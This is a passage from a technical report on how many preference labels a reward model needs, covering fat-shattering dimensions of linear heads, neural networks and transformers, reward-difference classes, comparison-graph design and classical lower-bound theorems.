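For example, let p = 4,096 and BL = 5 logits. At γ = 0.1 the dimension is 2,500. At γ = 0.05 the formula (BL/γ)² gives 10,000, which exceeds the number of features, so the dimension is 4,096. Without a limit on the weights, the dimension is 4,096 at every scale, because multiplying w by a large enough number widens any gap to at least γ.

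With L = 1, a weight vector w of length 5 can give a reward of 5 logits to a response whose features point in the same direction as w. In the hard case, however, each of the 2,500 responses in the shattered set has a reward of only +0.1 or −0.1. The class is hard to learn because it allows thousands of small, unrelated preferences, and a label for one gives no information about the others.

Real features are rarely this evenly spread. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning*, show that neither p nor the squared length alone accurately predicts the sample complexity when a few directions account for most of the variance.

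### Neural networks

Most published results on neural networks give upper bounds on the fat-shattering dimension. A lower bound on the number of labels requires a lower bound on the dimension, because an upper bound of a billion, for example, still allows the dimension to be 3.

ReLU networks, a common kind, are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves nearly matching bounds on the largest VC-dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in L layers. It is at least c·WL·log(W/L) and at most C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. The same bounds hold for the pseudo-dimension, and for fat(γ) at every γ if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because scaling up the output layer widens every gap as much as needed.

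The network behind their lower bound stores a list of answers in the binary digits of each of its main weights. The input selects one weight and one digit position, and the later layers read off that digit. For instance, their formulas give a network with 23 layers and about 7 billion weights, each storing 52 answers, which shatters 364 billion inputs. However, it also needs about 7 billion input units.

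A real network couldn't do this with ordinary weights. A weight stored in 16 bits has at most 2^16 values, so a network with W such weights computes at most 2^(16W) different functions. Shattering m points takes at least 2^m functions, so the dimension is at most 16W, or 112 billion for 7 billion weights. The count doesn't depend on how the network uses its weights, so the bound applies to any architecture.

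Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, takes a different approach and limits the size of the weights rather than their number. In the version that Anthony and Bartlett present, the sum of the absolute weights into each unit is at most V, and each unit applies a smooth function with a limited range. For a network with ℓ layers and n inputs, the bound on fat(γ) grows in proportion to

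V^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) · log n / γ^(2ℓ).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a very wide network can have a small dimension if its weights are small. But it depends strongly on depth. With two layers, halving γ multiplies the bound by 16 and doubling V multiplies it by 64. With ten layers, those factors are about a million and about 10^33. Anthony and Bartlett also give a bound for networks with limited weights that does depend on the number of weights, W. At a fixed depth, it is roughly proportional to W and depends on V and γ only through logarithms.

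### What is known about transformers

Reward models for text are usually transformers, which neither kind of theorem covers directly. A transformer's attention step averages information from different tokens, using weights that depend on the input through exponentials, so the output is not a piecewise linear function of the input. Attention also multiplies computed quantities by one another, which Bartlett's kind of network does not do.

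Some general results apply. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed architecture has a finite pseudo-dimension even if its weights and inputs are unbounded. Other papers get explicit upper bounds by counting the steps of the computation. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) counts weights, arithmetic operations and exponentials, and the number of exponentials grows with the square of the input length. *Parrot Mind* (2023) uses a bound of order t²d² for a computation with t operations and d weights. For 7 billion weights and an input of 1,000 tokens, at roughly two operations per weight and token, this is about 10^46, ignoring constants, compared with 112 billion from the simple count for 16-bit weights.

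The gap between upper and lower bounds is much wider for transformers than for ReLU networks. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026), the upper bound grows as n⁴ with the input length n, while the lower bound grows only as n. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds in terms of depth, number of weights and input length, but its upper-bound argument relies on hard attention, where the ranking of tokens acts as a switch. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) notes that the upper and lower bounds still don't match for networks with sigmoid-like operations.

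A simpler way to get a lower bound is to use a smaller class contained in the original one. The larger class can produce every pattern that the smaller one can, so its dimension is at least as large. A transformer with a linear output layer can represent every linear reward on its own features, since training could change only the last layer. The dimension of those linear rewards is therefore a lower bound for the whole transformer.

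### The whole network or a linear head

To calculate a bound, a developer has to choose which class to measure. One option is the class of all functions the network can compute, which Luo and colleagues use for a fully connected ReLU network fitted to comparisons. The statistical part of their error bound grows roughly as the square root of (depth × number of weights / number of labels). This part is informative only when labels outnumber weights, so a large model would require billions of labels.

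A lower bound based on the whole network assumes that the true reward could be any of these functions, including those that look up unrelated answers in the digits of a weight. Hardly anyone believes human preferences look like this, so the bound would be correct for the class but almost useless for estimating how many labels the project needs.

The other option is to treat the features as fixed and measure only the last layer, the linear head. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) analyses such a model, a logistic regression on embeddings of the user, the prompt and the responses, with a limit on the length of the weight vector and embeddings of length at most 1. Measuring only the head assumes that training on the preference labels doesn't change the features and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the developer also trains the rest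 of the network, the first assumption fails, but the head's dimension is still a lower bound on the full network's dimension because the full network's reward class contains the head's.

The two options can give very different results. The linear head with 4,096 features and BL = 5 had a dimension of 2,500 at γ = 0.1, while the ReLU network that stores answers in its weights had a dimension of 364 billion, nearly 150 million times as large.

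The smaller number still depends on two assumptions that the developer has to justify. The first is that the prompts and responses can produce thousands of nearly orthogonal feature vectors, because otherwise the shattered set doesn't exist. The second is the limit B on the weights, since the dimension grows with B² until it reaches p. If half that limit is enough to describe people's preferences, the dimension falls from 2,500 to 625.

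## Moving from rewards to comparisons between two responses

The dimensions calculated so far count single responses, which would suit labels that rate one response at a time. A preference label depends only on the reward difference Δ between two responses, so the relevant dimension is that of the difference class, which contains Δ for every reward function r in the reward class. Each input to Δ is a comparison, consisting of a prompt and two responses to it. The definition of γ-shattering stays the same, with comparisons in place of responses and reward differences in place of rewards.

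The alignment dimension of Hanneke and colleagues is a close precedent. It counts pairs of responses, but only for rewards of 0 or 1. The next four results are for real-valued rewards. They do not come from a published source, but each follows from the definitions in a few lines.

### Rewards that depend only on the prompt

Let the reward class consist of all functions r(x,y) = b(x), where b can give each prompt any value from 0 to 1 logit. For any number of prompts, with one response to each and every threshold set at 0.5, the class produces every pattern with margin γ = 0.5, because b can be 0 or 1 at each prompt independently. Its fat-shattering dimension is therefore infinite at every scale up to 0.5. But two responses to the same prompt always get the same reward, so the difference class contains only the zero function and has dimension 0.

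A developer who used the reward class's dimension in a lower bound would conclude that no number of preference labels is enough, even though the task needs none. Few developers would choose this class, but larger classes can contain it. If a reward model computes w·φ(x,y) + b(x) with no restriction on b, the reward class has infinite dimension. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels b(x), and the class of differences w·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y')) has finite dimension.

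### Pairing up shattered responses

Suppose the reward class γ-shatters 2d responses, two for each of d prompts. Let y_i and y_i' be the responses to prompt i, with thresholds t_i and t_i'. To put comparison i "above", choose a pattern with y_i above and y_i' below. Then

r(y_i) − r(y_i') ≥ (t_i + γ) − (t_i' − γ) = (t_i − t_i') + 2γ.

If the reward for y_i is at least γ below t_i and the reward for y_i' is at least γ above t_i', the first reward minus the second is at most (t_i − t_i') − 2γ. If the positions are reversed, the difference is at least (t_i − t_i') + 2γ. The reward class allows either case at each prompt, regardless of the others, so the difference class shatters the d comparisons at scale 2γ, with thresholds t_i − t_i'.

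The condition of two responses per prompt excludes rewards that depend only on the prompt, because these rewards always give both responses the same value and so can't shatter them.

For linear rewards we can calculate the dimension of the difference class directly. The difference w·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y')) is a linear function of a vector whose length is at most 2L. If every such vector can occur, the formula for linear rewards gives

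fat(γ) = min(p, ⌊(2BL/γ)²⌋).

With p = 4,096 features and BL = 5 logits, this is 4,096 at γ = 0.1, whereas the reward class has dimension 2,500. So the difference class can also have the larger dimension. However, a feature difference reaches the full length 2L only when the two responses have opposite features. If the 2,500 shattered responses have orthogonal features and form 1,250 pairs, the pairing argument gives 1,250 comparisons at γ = 0.2.

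### Shattered comparisons contain no cycle

No class of reward functions can shatter all three comparisons among responses A, B and C to one prompt with a margin γ > 0. For every reward function, the reward differences for A with B, B with C, and C with A add up to zero. If a class shattered these comparisons with thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, some reward function would put all three differences at least γ above their thresholds, which requires θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ ≤ −3γ. Another would put all three at least γ below, which requires θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 3γ. Both inequalities cannot hold when γ is positive.

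The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Listing a comparison in the opposite order only reverses the sign of its difference. A set of comparisons among k responses that contains no cycle has at most k − 1 members. So if a developer collects all 36 comparisons among 9 responses, no reward class can shatter more than 8 of them. With 1,000 prompts of this kind, the limit is 8,000 out of 36,000. (Statistical dependence between labels on the same responses is a separate problem.)

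The number of comparisons a class shatters also depends on the scale γ. Consider 9 responses to one prompt, with rewards that can be any numbers from 0 to 1. If one response appears in all 8 comparisons, we can give it a reward of 0.5 and each of the others 0.5 + γ or 0.5 − γ, so the class shatters these comparisons at every scale up to 0.5. If the 8 comparisons form a chain, with each response compared to the next, the class shatters them only up to γ = 0.125, because eight steps of γ in the same direction must fit between 0 and 1.

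Above γ = 0.5, two shattered comparisons can't share a response, so only 4 comparisons can still be shattered, and they stay shattered until γ = 1. The limit of 4 also applies to the alignment dimension of Hanneke and colleagues, because if A must beat B and B must beat C, B would need rewards of 0 and 1 at once.

### From reward differences to preference probabilities

Theorems about random labels often measure shattering in label probabilities rather than logits. If every reward difference lies in [−M, M], the slope of σ on that interval is between σ'(M) = σ(M)(1 − σ(M)) and 1/4.

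If the difference class shatters some comparisons at scale γ with thresholds θ_i, then the preference probabilities σ(Δ) shatter them with thresholds σ(θ_i), at a scale of at least σ'(M)·γ. Conversely, if the probabilities shatter a set at scale γ/4, the differences shatter it at scale γ, because the slope is at most 1/4. Hence

fat_P(γ/4) ≤ fat_Δ(γ) ≤ fat_P(σ'(M)·γ),

where fat_Δ is the dimension of the difference class and fat_P that of the preference probabilities.

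For M = 5 logits, σ'(M) is 0.0066, so a scale of 0.1 logits becomes somewhere between 0.00066 and 0.025 in probability. The thresholds usually determine where in this range the scale falls. In the hard case for linear rewards, the thresholds are zero and the differences are +0.1 or −0.1 logits, so the preference probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5% and the scale is 0.025. The factor σ'(M) is needed only if the thresholds lie close to M or −M, where people nearly always make the same choice.

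### Upper bounds for differences

The dimension of the reward class can still put an upper bound on that of the difference class. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, study classes that combine k functions by a fixed rule, such as taking their maximum or mean. A reward difference combines two functions by subtraction. The paper's definition of the dimension uses the half-width, so its scales need no conversion.

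One of their theorems covers any rule that commutes with shifts, meaning that subtracting a constant from every input subtracts the same constant from the output. Subtraction doesn't commute with shifts, since (a − c) − (b − c) is still a − b. According to the theorem, if the component classes have dimension 0 at some scale, so does the combination. This conclusion also fails for subtraction, because the class of all rewards from 0 to 1 on 9 responses has dimension 0 at γ = 0.75, but its difference class has dimension 4.

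Another of their theorems does apply. It assumes that all rewards lie between −R and R, and that changing each input by at most t changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of t. For subtraction the multiple is 2. The theorem then gives, for γ below 2R,

fat_Δ(γ) ≤ C · fat(cεγ) · Log(4R/γ)^(1+ε).

Here fat is the dimension of the reward class, ε is any number between 0 and log 2, Log is the larger of the natural logarithm and 1, and C and c are unspecified constants. The bound therefore shows how the dimension can grow, but we can't calculate a numerical bound from it.

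The bound can also be far too large, because it allows a different reward function for each of the two responses. For rewards that depend only on the prompt, the bound is infinite. For linear rewards, Attias and Kontorovich prove a sharper bound proportional to (BL/γ)², without the logarithm of the scale. The direct calculation gives the same growth rate with an explicit constant.

The lower bound on the dimension must still come from a direct calculation or from pairing up shattered responses. The upper bounds limit how far the dimension can exceed that lower bound. They need some care, because Attias and Kontorovich found mistakes in several earlier proofs of such bounds, including some of their own.

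### From compared pairs to uncompared pairs

Developers also need reward differences for pairs that nobody labelled. If A, B and C are the rewards of three responses and we know A − B and B − C, we can add them to get A − C, but the errors add up too. The comparison graph shows how many differences we have to add for a given pair. Its nodes are the responses, and an edge joins two responses if people compared them.

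In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analyse k items with bounded, unrelated rewards and n labels on pairs chosen in advance. They represent the compared pairs as a graph with Laplacian L, a k × k matrix. If e is the vector of errors in the k estimated rewards, then eᵀLe is the average of (e_i − e_j)² over the labelled comparisons.

For k rewards and a large enough number n of labelled comparisons, the best achievable mean squared error on the labelled pairs is provably of order k/n, whatever the graph of compared pairs. This fits the limit of k − 1 shattered comparisons, since k rewards have only k − 1 independent differences. The shape of the graph therefore hardly matters for a lower bound that measures error on the same distribution of pairs as the labelled ones.

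The graph's shape does matter for the total squared error in the k rewards, after fixing their average at zero. Shah and colleagues show that this error is at most of order k/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. When λ₂ is small, some large pattern of errors barely changes the differences on labelled pairs, so the labels give little information about it. λ₂ is at most 2/(k − 1) for any graph, and the smallest possible total error is of order k²/n. Comparing all pairs achieves this order, as does a star, where one response appears in every comparison. For a chain, the worst-case error is between orders k³/n and k⁴/n.

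The same paper tests these predictions in simulations and with paid workers. It reports three experiments, each with 140 workers, on comparing circle areas, people's ages and distances between cities. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five graphs. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest. The workers' judgements need not follow the assumed choice model, as the simulated ones do, so they are better evidence that the effect matters in practice.

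### A chain against a star

Suppose a developer has 3,200 labels for 9 responses whose rewards are nearly equal. A chain or a star compares 8 pairs of responses, so each pair gets 400 labels. The estimated reward difference for each compared pair then has a standard deviation of 1/√(400 × 0.25) = 0.1 logits.

In the chain, the estimated difference between the first response and the last is the sum of 8 estimates. If their errors are independent, its standard deviation is √8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28. In the star, any two outer responses are two steps apart, so the standard deviation is √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14. Spreading the same labels evenly over all 36 pairs gives each pair only about 89 votes, but every difference is then also estimated through many indirect routes.

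| Comparisons | Votes per pair | Typical error, compared pairs | Typical error, all 36 pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 400 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Star | 400 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| All pairs | 89 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square values in logits, and they are equal on the compared pairs, as Shah and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect. The gap between the designs widens with the number of responses. With 101 responses and 400 votes per compared pair, the estimated reward difference between the ends of a chain has a standard deviation of 1 logit, while the figure for two outer responses in a star is still 0.14.

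Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, extend this calculation to any graph by treating it as an electrical circuit with a unit resistor for each compared pair. The resistance between two responses replaces the path length. It equals the path length in a chain or a star, and extra routes lower it. With enough votes per pair, the relative error in the Bradley–Terry strengths e^r grows with the square root of the resistance. Their method takes the log of the win ratio for each pair and finds the rewards that best fit all these logs. They also prove that no method can reduce the error further, except by factors that depend on the required confidence and on how unequal the strengths are.

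A star can be less accurate than a chain when the responses differ in strength. If the central response is 3 logits worse than 8 nearly equal ones, almost everyone rejects it, and each label gives little information about the size of the difference. With 400 votes per pair, the standard deviation of the estimated difference between two outer responses rises to about 0.33, compared with 0.26 between the ends of a chain through the 8 better responses. A developer who compares every new response with one weak baseline may therefore lose much of the star's benefit.

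Scalar ratings need no comparison graph, because each rating applies to a single response. But Shah and colleagues found that comparisons are often less noisy. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response a worker had rated higher. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than converted ratings in six of the seven tasks. The rates were 6% and 17% for circle areas, and 40% and 42% for spelling mistakes. Workers also finished the comparison tasks faster. In theory, the number of labels required grows in the same way with the number of items for both methods, so the choice depends mainly on the noise in each judgement.

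### Connectivity when responses share features

In real reward models, a label on one pair also changes the predicted rewards of other responses with similar features, even if no chain of comparisons links them to that pair. The comparison graph alone therefore no longer determines the error on uncompared pairs.

In their paper on pairwise comparison data, Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity degree that takes the reward class into account. For two reward functions f and g in the class, they divide the mean squared disagreement between the functions' reward differences on the labelled comparisons by the variance of f − g over the test responses to each prompt. The connectivity degree λ is the smallest value this ratio can take. If λ is close to zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on the labelled pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

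For example, suppose a linear reward depends on length and accuracy, and every labelled pair contains two responses of equal length. The labels then provide no information about the weight on length. If the test responses differ in length, λ is zero, and more labels of the same kind won't help.

Their theorem covers the case where the true reward lies in the class and rewards are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in reward differences on test pairs is at most a constant times

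(1/λ) · [complexity of the difference class + M_B·√(log(2/δ)/n)],

where M_B depends on the bound on the rewards. The constant also grows with that bound. The complexity term measures how closely functions in the class can match random signs on the n labelled comparisons. As with the fat-shattering dimension, the theorem applies it to the difference class rather than to the rewards themselves.

For k unrelated rewards, λ equals k times Shah and colleagues' eigenvalue λ₂. With 9 responses, λ is about 0.14 for the chain and 1.13 for the star. The theorem's bound is therefore 8 times larger for the chain than for the star, but the average squared error in the worked example is only about twice as large. The two ratios differ because λ depends on the single worst pattern of errors.

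In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied the connectivity λ by choosing rejected responses that were mostly very bad or mostly very good. Both extremes lowered λ, from 3.3 under uniform sampling to 0.03 and 0.006. Accuracy was reliably poor when λ was low, but a high λ did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise λ helped only when the true margins were already large, and did not make up for the small margins when most responses were nearly tied.

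They also trained linear heads on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, keeping the features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed. They tested every head on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Average margin (logits) | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
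| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and its accuracy was higher than that of the two safety-focused datasets. Accuracy did not always rise with connectivity, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly higher accuracy. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences, such as subject matter and label quality. The experiment supports using λ to warn of poor coverage more than to predict accuracy.

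### Best-of-N preference data

Developers can change both margins and connectivity by how they select pairs. A common procedure samples N responses and pairs the best one with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. In their paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger N widens the margins a reward model learns but can weaken connectivity.

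In a simpler version, the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. The Bradley–Terry fit's reward difference between y and y' then approaches N·log(F(y)/F(y')), plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59, so the learned margin grows by about 0.59 logits with each extra candidate. The fit orders the responses correctly, but the size of the differences depends on N, so a tolerance of 0.1 logits doesn't mean the same thing for N = 2 and N = 16.

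If the rejected response comes from the same set of candidates and the best one always wins, the labels contain no noise and generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. A lower bound that relies on Bradley–Terry noise therefore does not automatically apply to them. For a bounded reward class, the fit still approaches that of the simpler version as N grows.

As N increases, the comparison graph concentrates on fewer pairs of responses. When the rejected response is a fresh draw, the graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre. When the rejected response is the worst of N, nearly all comparisons are between the best and worst possible responses, so the labels give little information about the order of those in between. For the fresh-draw version, the paper's lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with N, but part of its upper bound does not fall with N because the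 star still links every response to the best one.

In simulations with fresh draws, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few labelled pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

On UltraFeedback prompts, where another reward model supplied the labels, large N again helped most with small datasets, but N = 2 was never more accurate, even with larger datasets. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses.

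To find the best of N responses, Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which they say takes log₂N comparisons, but log₂N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for N = 2. The larger N saves human effort only if annotators can pick the best of 16 responses much faster than by comparing them two at a time.

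## The theorems that turn the dimension into a minimum number of examples

A theorem is needed to convert the fat-shattering dimension of a difference class into a minimum number of labels. Most of these theorems date from the 1990s, and they differ in what the learner sees, which can be a random yes-or-no label, a noisy number or an exact number. No published theorem appears to state a fat-shattering lower bound specifically for reward models, so a developer has to find one whose assumptions fit the feedback.

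### Preference labels as probabilistic concepts

Kearns and Schapire introduced the model that best fits preference labels. In their model, a probabilistic concept is a function c that gives each input x a probability c(x). Inputs come from an unknown distribution, and each has a label that is 1 with probability c(x) and 0 otherwise. The learner never sees c(x). In one of their examples, a weather forecaster may announce a 70% chance of rain, but the next day is either wet or dry, and no later day will have exactly the same conditions.

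Bradley–Terry labels fit this model exactly. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the label favours y with probability σ(Δ). The class of probabilistic concepts consists of σ(Δ) for every Δ in the difference class. A lower bound for learning this class from random labels therefore applies to fitting a reward model, provided the labels are independent. The labels would still fit the model if σ were replaced by any other fixed rule that turns a reward difference into a choice probability.

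Kearns and Schapire distinguish predicting the more likely label, which for comparisons means ranking the two responses, from the harder goal of estimating the probability. They call a fitted function an (α, γ)-good model of probability if it is within γ of c(x) except on a share α of the inputs. (They write ε for this share, but this report uses ε for the mean absolute error in logits.) In this definition γ is a difference in probability.

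### Counting what the labels can reveal

Suppose a class of probabilistic concepts shatters d inputs with half-width w. Kearns and Schapire prove that any method needs at least

⌊d · log₂(e) / 8⌋

examples to produce an (α, γ)-good model with probability at least 1 − δ, if γ ≤ w and α + δ ≤ 1/8. Since log₂(e)/8 ≈ 0.18, a dimension of 1,000 gives 180 examples. The proof has four steps.

1. Let every example be equally likely to be any of the d shattered inputs. For each of the 2^d patterns, keep one function that produces it, and choose the true function at random from these.
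2. Count a mistake at an input if the fitted and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of its threshold. The fitted probability is then off by more than w, so an (α, γ)-good model makes mistakes on at most a share α of the inputs.
3. For a given sequence of m inputs there are only 2^m possible sequences of labels, so the method can return at most 2^m different functions. Each of these makes mistakes on fewer than a quarter of the inputs for only a few of the possible true functions. Their share is at most e^(−d/8), for the same reason that d tosses of a fair coin rarely give fewer than d/4 heads.
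4. The chance of a mistake rate below a quarter is therefore at most 2^m · e^(−d/8).

For d = 1,000 and m = 179, this chance is at most 0.40. The method therefore makes mistakes on at least a quarter of the inputs with probability at least 0.60, so its expected mistake rate is at least 0.15. A method that met the guarantee would have an expected mistake rate below α + δ, which is at most 0.125. The rate of 0.15 is an average over the possible true functions, so the method fails the guarantee for at least one of them.

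The theorem also covers methods that return a function outside the class, because step 3 counts outputs and does not depend on what they are. It can also be restated for mean error, since a method with a mistake rate above 1/16 has a mean error in probability above w/16. Keeping the mean error at or below w/16 with probability 15/16 therefore also requires 180 examples.

However, the bound is very loose for preference labels because step 3 allows each label to carry a full bit of information. If annotators choose y with probability 52.5% when it is the better response and 47.5% when it is the worse one, a label carries only about 0.0018 bits about which response is better. The paper's upper bound is also loose. It uses the pseudo-dimension, and when that is 1,000, the bound requires about 11 billion examples to measure the squared loss of every function in the class to within 0.01 with 95%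 confidence. Kearns and Schapire say that the pseudo-dimension, when finite, characterises the sample size, but they mean this only up to powers of the accuracy and confidence parameters.

### The tolerance and the width

The condition γ ≤ w is necessary, as Kearns and Schapire show with the class of all functions whose value at each input is either ½ − w or ½ + w. This class shatters every set of inputs, so its dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs. But the constant prediction ½ is never off by more than w, so a developer who accepts errors of that size needs no labels.

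The equivalent for reward models is a class where every true difference is +0.1 or −0.1 logits. A developer who tolerates errors of 2.5 percentage points can call every pair a tie. A lower bound must therefore measure the dimension at a scale no finer than the tolerance.

Simon (1993), in *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*, improved the bound to one that grows as the tolerance shrinks. Learning a class C with an (α, γ)-good model of probability takes a number of examples of order

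(d_C(γ) − 1) / (αγ²).

The factor 1/γ² is, up to a constant, the number of flips usually needed to tell apart two coins whose biases differ by about γ. The factor 1/α normally comes from a distribution that puts most of its weight on one uninformative input, so that informative inputs appear in only a small share of the examples. This would also explain the "−1", since one input is set aside as the uninformative one.

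Simon applies the bound to non-decreasing probabilities, where d_C(γ) is at least of order 1/γ. The minimum number of examples is therefore at least of order 1/(αγ³), and halving γ multiplies this bound by eight. He also gives an algorithm that repeatedly splits the domain and comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound. For γ = 0.025 and α = 0.1, 1/(αγ³) is 640,000, leaving out the constant. Kearns and Schapire's theorem gives a minimum of 3 examples for the same class and tolerance.

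### Labels that are nearly certain

d_C(γ) is one of two functions that Simon defines using variants of γ-shattering. It can't be the fat-shattering dimension, because the bound would then be false. The definition of shattering requires each function to be at least γ away from the thresholds but sets no upper limit on the distance.

A class in which the reward difference on each of 1,000 comparisons is either +5 or −5 logits, in any combination, has a fat-shattering dimension of 1,000 at every scale up to 5 logits. But annotators choose the better response 99.3% of the time, so one label nearly always shows whether the difference is +5 or −5. About 2,000 randomly drawn labels are enough to get the difference exactly right on more than 90% of the comparisons. Simon's expression would give about 100 million for d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, and would grow without limit as γ approaches zero.

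So the difficulty comes from near-ties. A class that can produce every pattern with large differences may exclude small differences, and then a developer doesn't need to ask many people about the same pair.

### Convex classes contain the near-ties

Many reward classes are convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of any two of its functions, and so they include the small differences. For these classes the fat-shattering dimension does give the factor 1/γ². None of the papers discussed here states the following lemma in this form, but its proof is elementary.

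**Lemma.** Suppose a convex class γ-shatters x₁, …, x_m with thresholds r₁, …, r_m. Then for every pattern of "above" and "below" labels on these points, the class contains a function that equals exactly r_i + γ at each x_i labeled "above" and r_i − γ at each x_i labeled "below".

The proof starts with x₁, in the case where the pattern requires "above" there. For any pattern on the remaining inputs, the class contains a function f that is above at x₁ and a function g that is below at x₁, both with that pattern elsewhere. Since f(x₁) ≥ r₁ + γ and g(x₁) ≤ r₁ − γ, some weighted average of f and g equals r₁ + γ at x₁. At every other input, f and g are on the same side of the threshold by at least γ, so their average is too. If the pattern requires "below" at x₁, the same argument gives the value r₁ − γ.

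For every pattern on x₂, …, x_m, we now have a function with the right value at x₁. Averaging two of these gives the right value at x₂ without changing the value at x₁. Repeating this for the remaining points makes every value exact after m rounds.

For example, let γ = 0.1, set both thresholds to zero, and suppose four functions give two comparisons the reward differences (1.1, 2.1), (−0.9, 0.5), (0.7, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.7). These cover all four patterns of above and below the thresholds, and most values are far from the thresholds. Averaging the first two functions gives (0.1, 1.3), and averaging the last two gives (0.1, −1.1). Averaging these two results gives (0.1, 0.1), which is exactly γ above both thresholds.

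The hard case now consists of m separate problems, one for each comparison. On comparison i, annotators choose y with probability σ(r_i + γ) or σ(r_i − γ), where γ is in logits. These probabilities differ by at most γ/2, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/γ² labels. If the signs are random and independent, labels on other comparisons don't help, because their probabilities depend only on their own signs. The total is therefore of order d/γ². For d = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, d/γ² is 100,000, compared with 180 from the counting argument. This figure omits the constant for Bradley–Terry labels, which still has to be worked out and depends on how far the thresholds lie from zero.

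Independent signs also explain why Kearns and Schapire had to count outputs. In a shattering class that isn't convex, the exact probability at one input may depend on the whole pattern, so a label there can reveal something about inputs that are missing from the data. A simpler proof therefore can't just assume that a method can only guess at inputs it has never seen. Counting outputs limits this information to one bit per label.

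Linear rewards with a bounded weight norm, non-decreasing rewards with a fixed range, and L-Lipschitz rewards each form a convex class. Subtracting the rewards of two responses preserves weighted averages, so the difference class of a convex reward class is also convex. The preference probabilities σ(Δ) usually don't form a convex class because σ is curved, but we can apply the lemma to the logits and convert to probabilities afterwards.

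The set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can compute is generally not convex either, since averaging the outputs of two networks may take a larger network. But the lemma applies to the linear heads on the network's current features, so the lower bound also holds for the whole network.

Two lower bounds from 2026 for preference learning have similar hard cases but use other dimensions. Hanneke and colleagues take d pairs of responses that are shattered under their definition, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which response has reward 1 and which has reward 0. A method that must choose only among responses from pairs missing from its training data selects one with reward 0 half the time. One label reveals which response in a pair is better, so their bound has no factor for repeated labels.

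*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies policies that choose one of K options for each input. It uses the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two outputs. This is the largest number of inputs for which we can name two options per input and find, for every combination of choices between them, a policy in the class that makes those choices. In the hard case, all options have the same underlying score except one, which is slightly better. The paper can set the scores to these near-ties directly because a policy class restricts only the choices. A bound for a reward class, which restricts the scores themselves, needs something like the lemma to show that the near-ties exist. The paper's bound also covers methods that choose their comparisons based on earlier labels.

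### Noisy ratings

Scalar ratings are numbers, so they need a different theorem. *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994) considers a learner who sees function values with independent noise added. It proves that, under mild conditions on the noise, a class is learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Under different conditions, which Gaussian noise satisfies, a polynomial number of examples is enough if and only if the dimension grows at most polynomially in 1/γ. Linear rewards of limited length meet this condition, since their dimension is at most (BL/γ)².

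For ratings, d is the dimension of the reward class itself. If the class is convex and the noise has standard deviation s, the lemma again gives a separate problem for each shattered response. When s is larger than γ, distinguishing r_i + γ from r_i − γ takes on the order of s²/γ² ratings, so the total is on the order of d·s²/γ². With s = 1 logit and γ = 0.1, that is 100d ratings, ignoring constants.

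### When one exact value gives everything away

Without noise, a class can have an infinite fat-shattering dimension and still be easy to learn. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, describe an example that they credit to Bartlett, Long and Williamson. Divide the inputs into d groups, numbered from 0 to d − 1, and give each group a bit, b₀ to b_{d−1}. The function's value at an input in group j is

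¾·b_j + ⅛·(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

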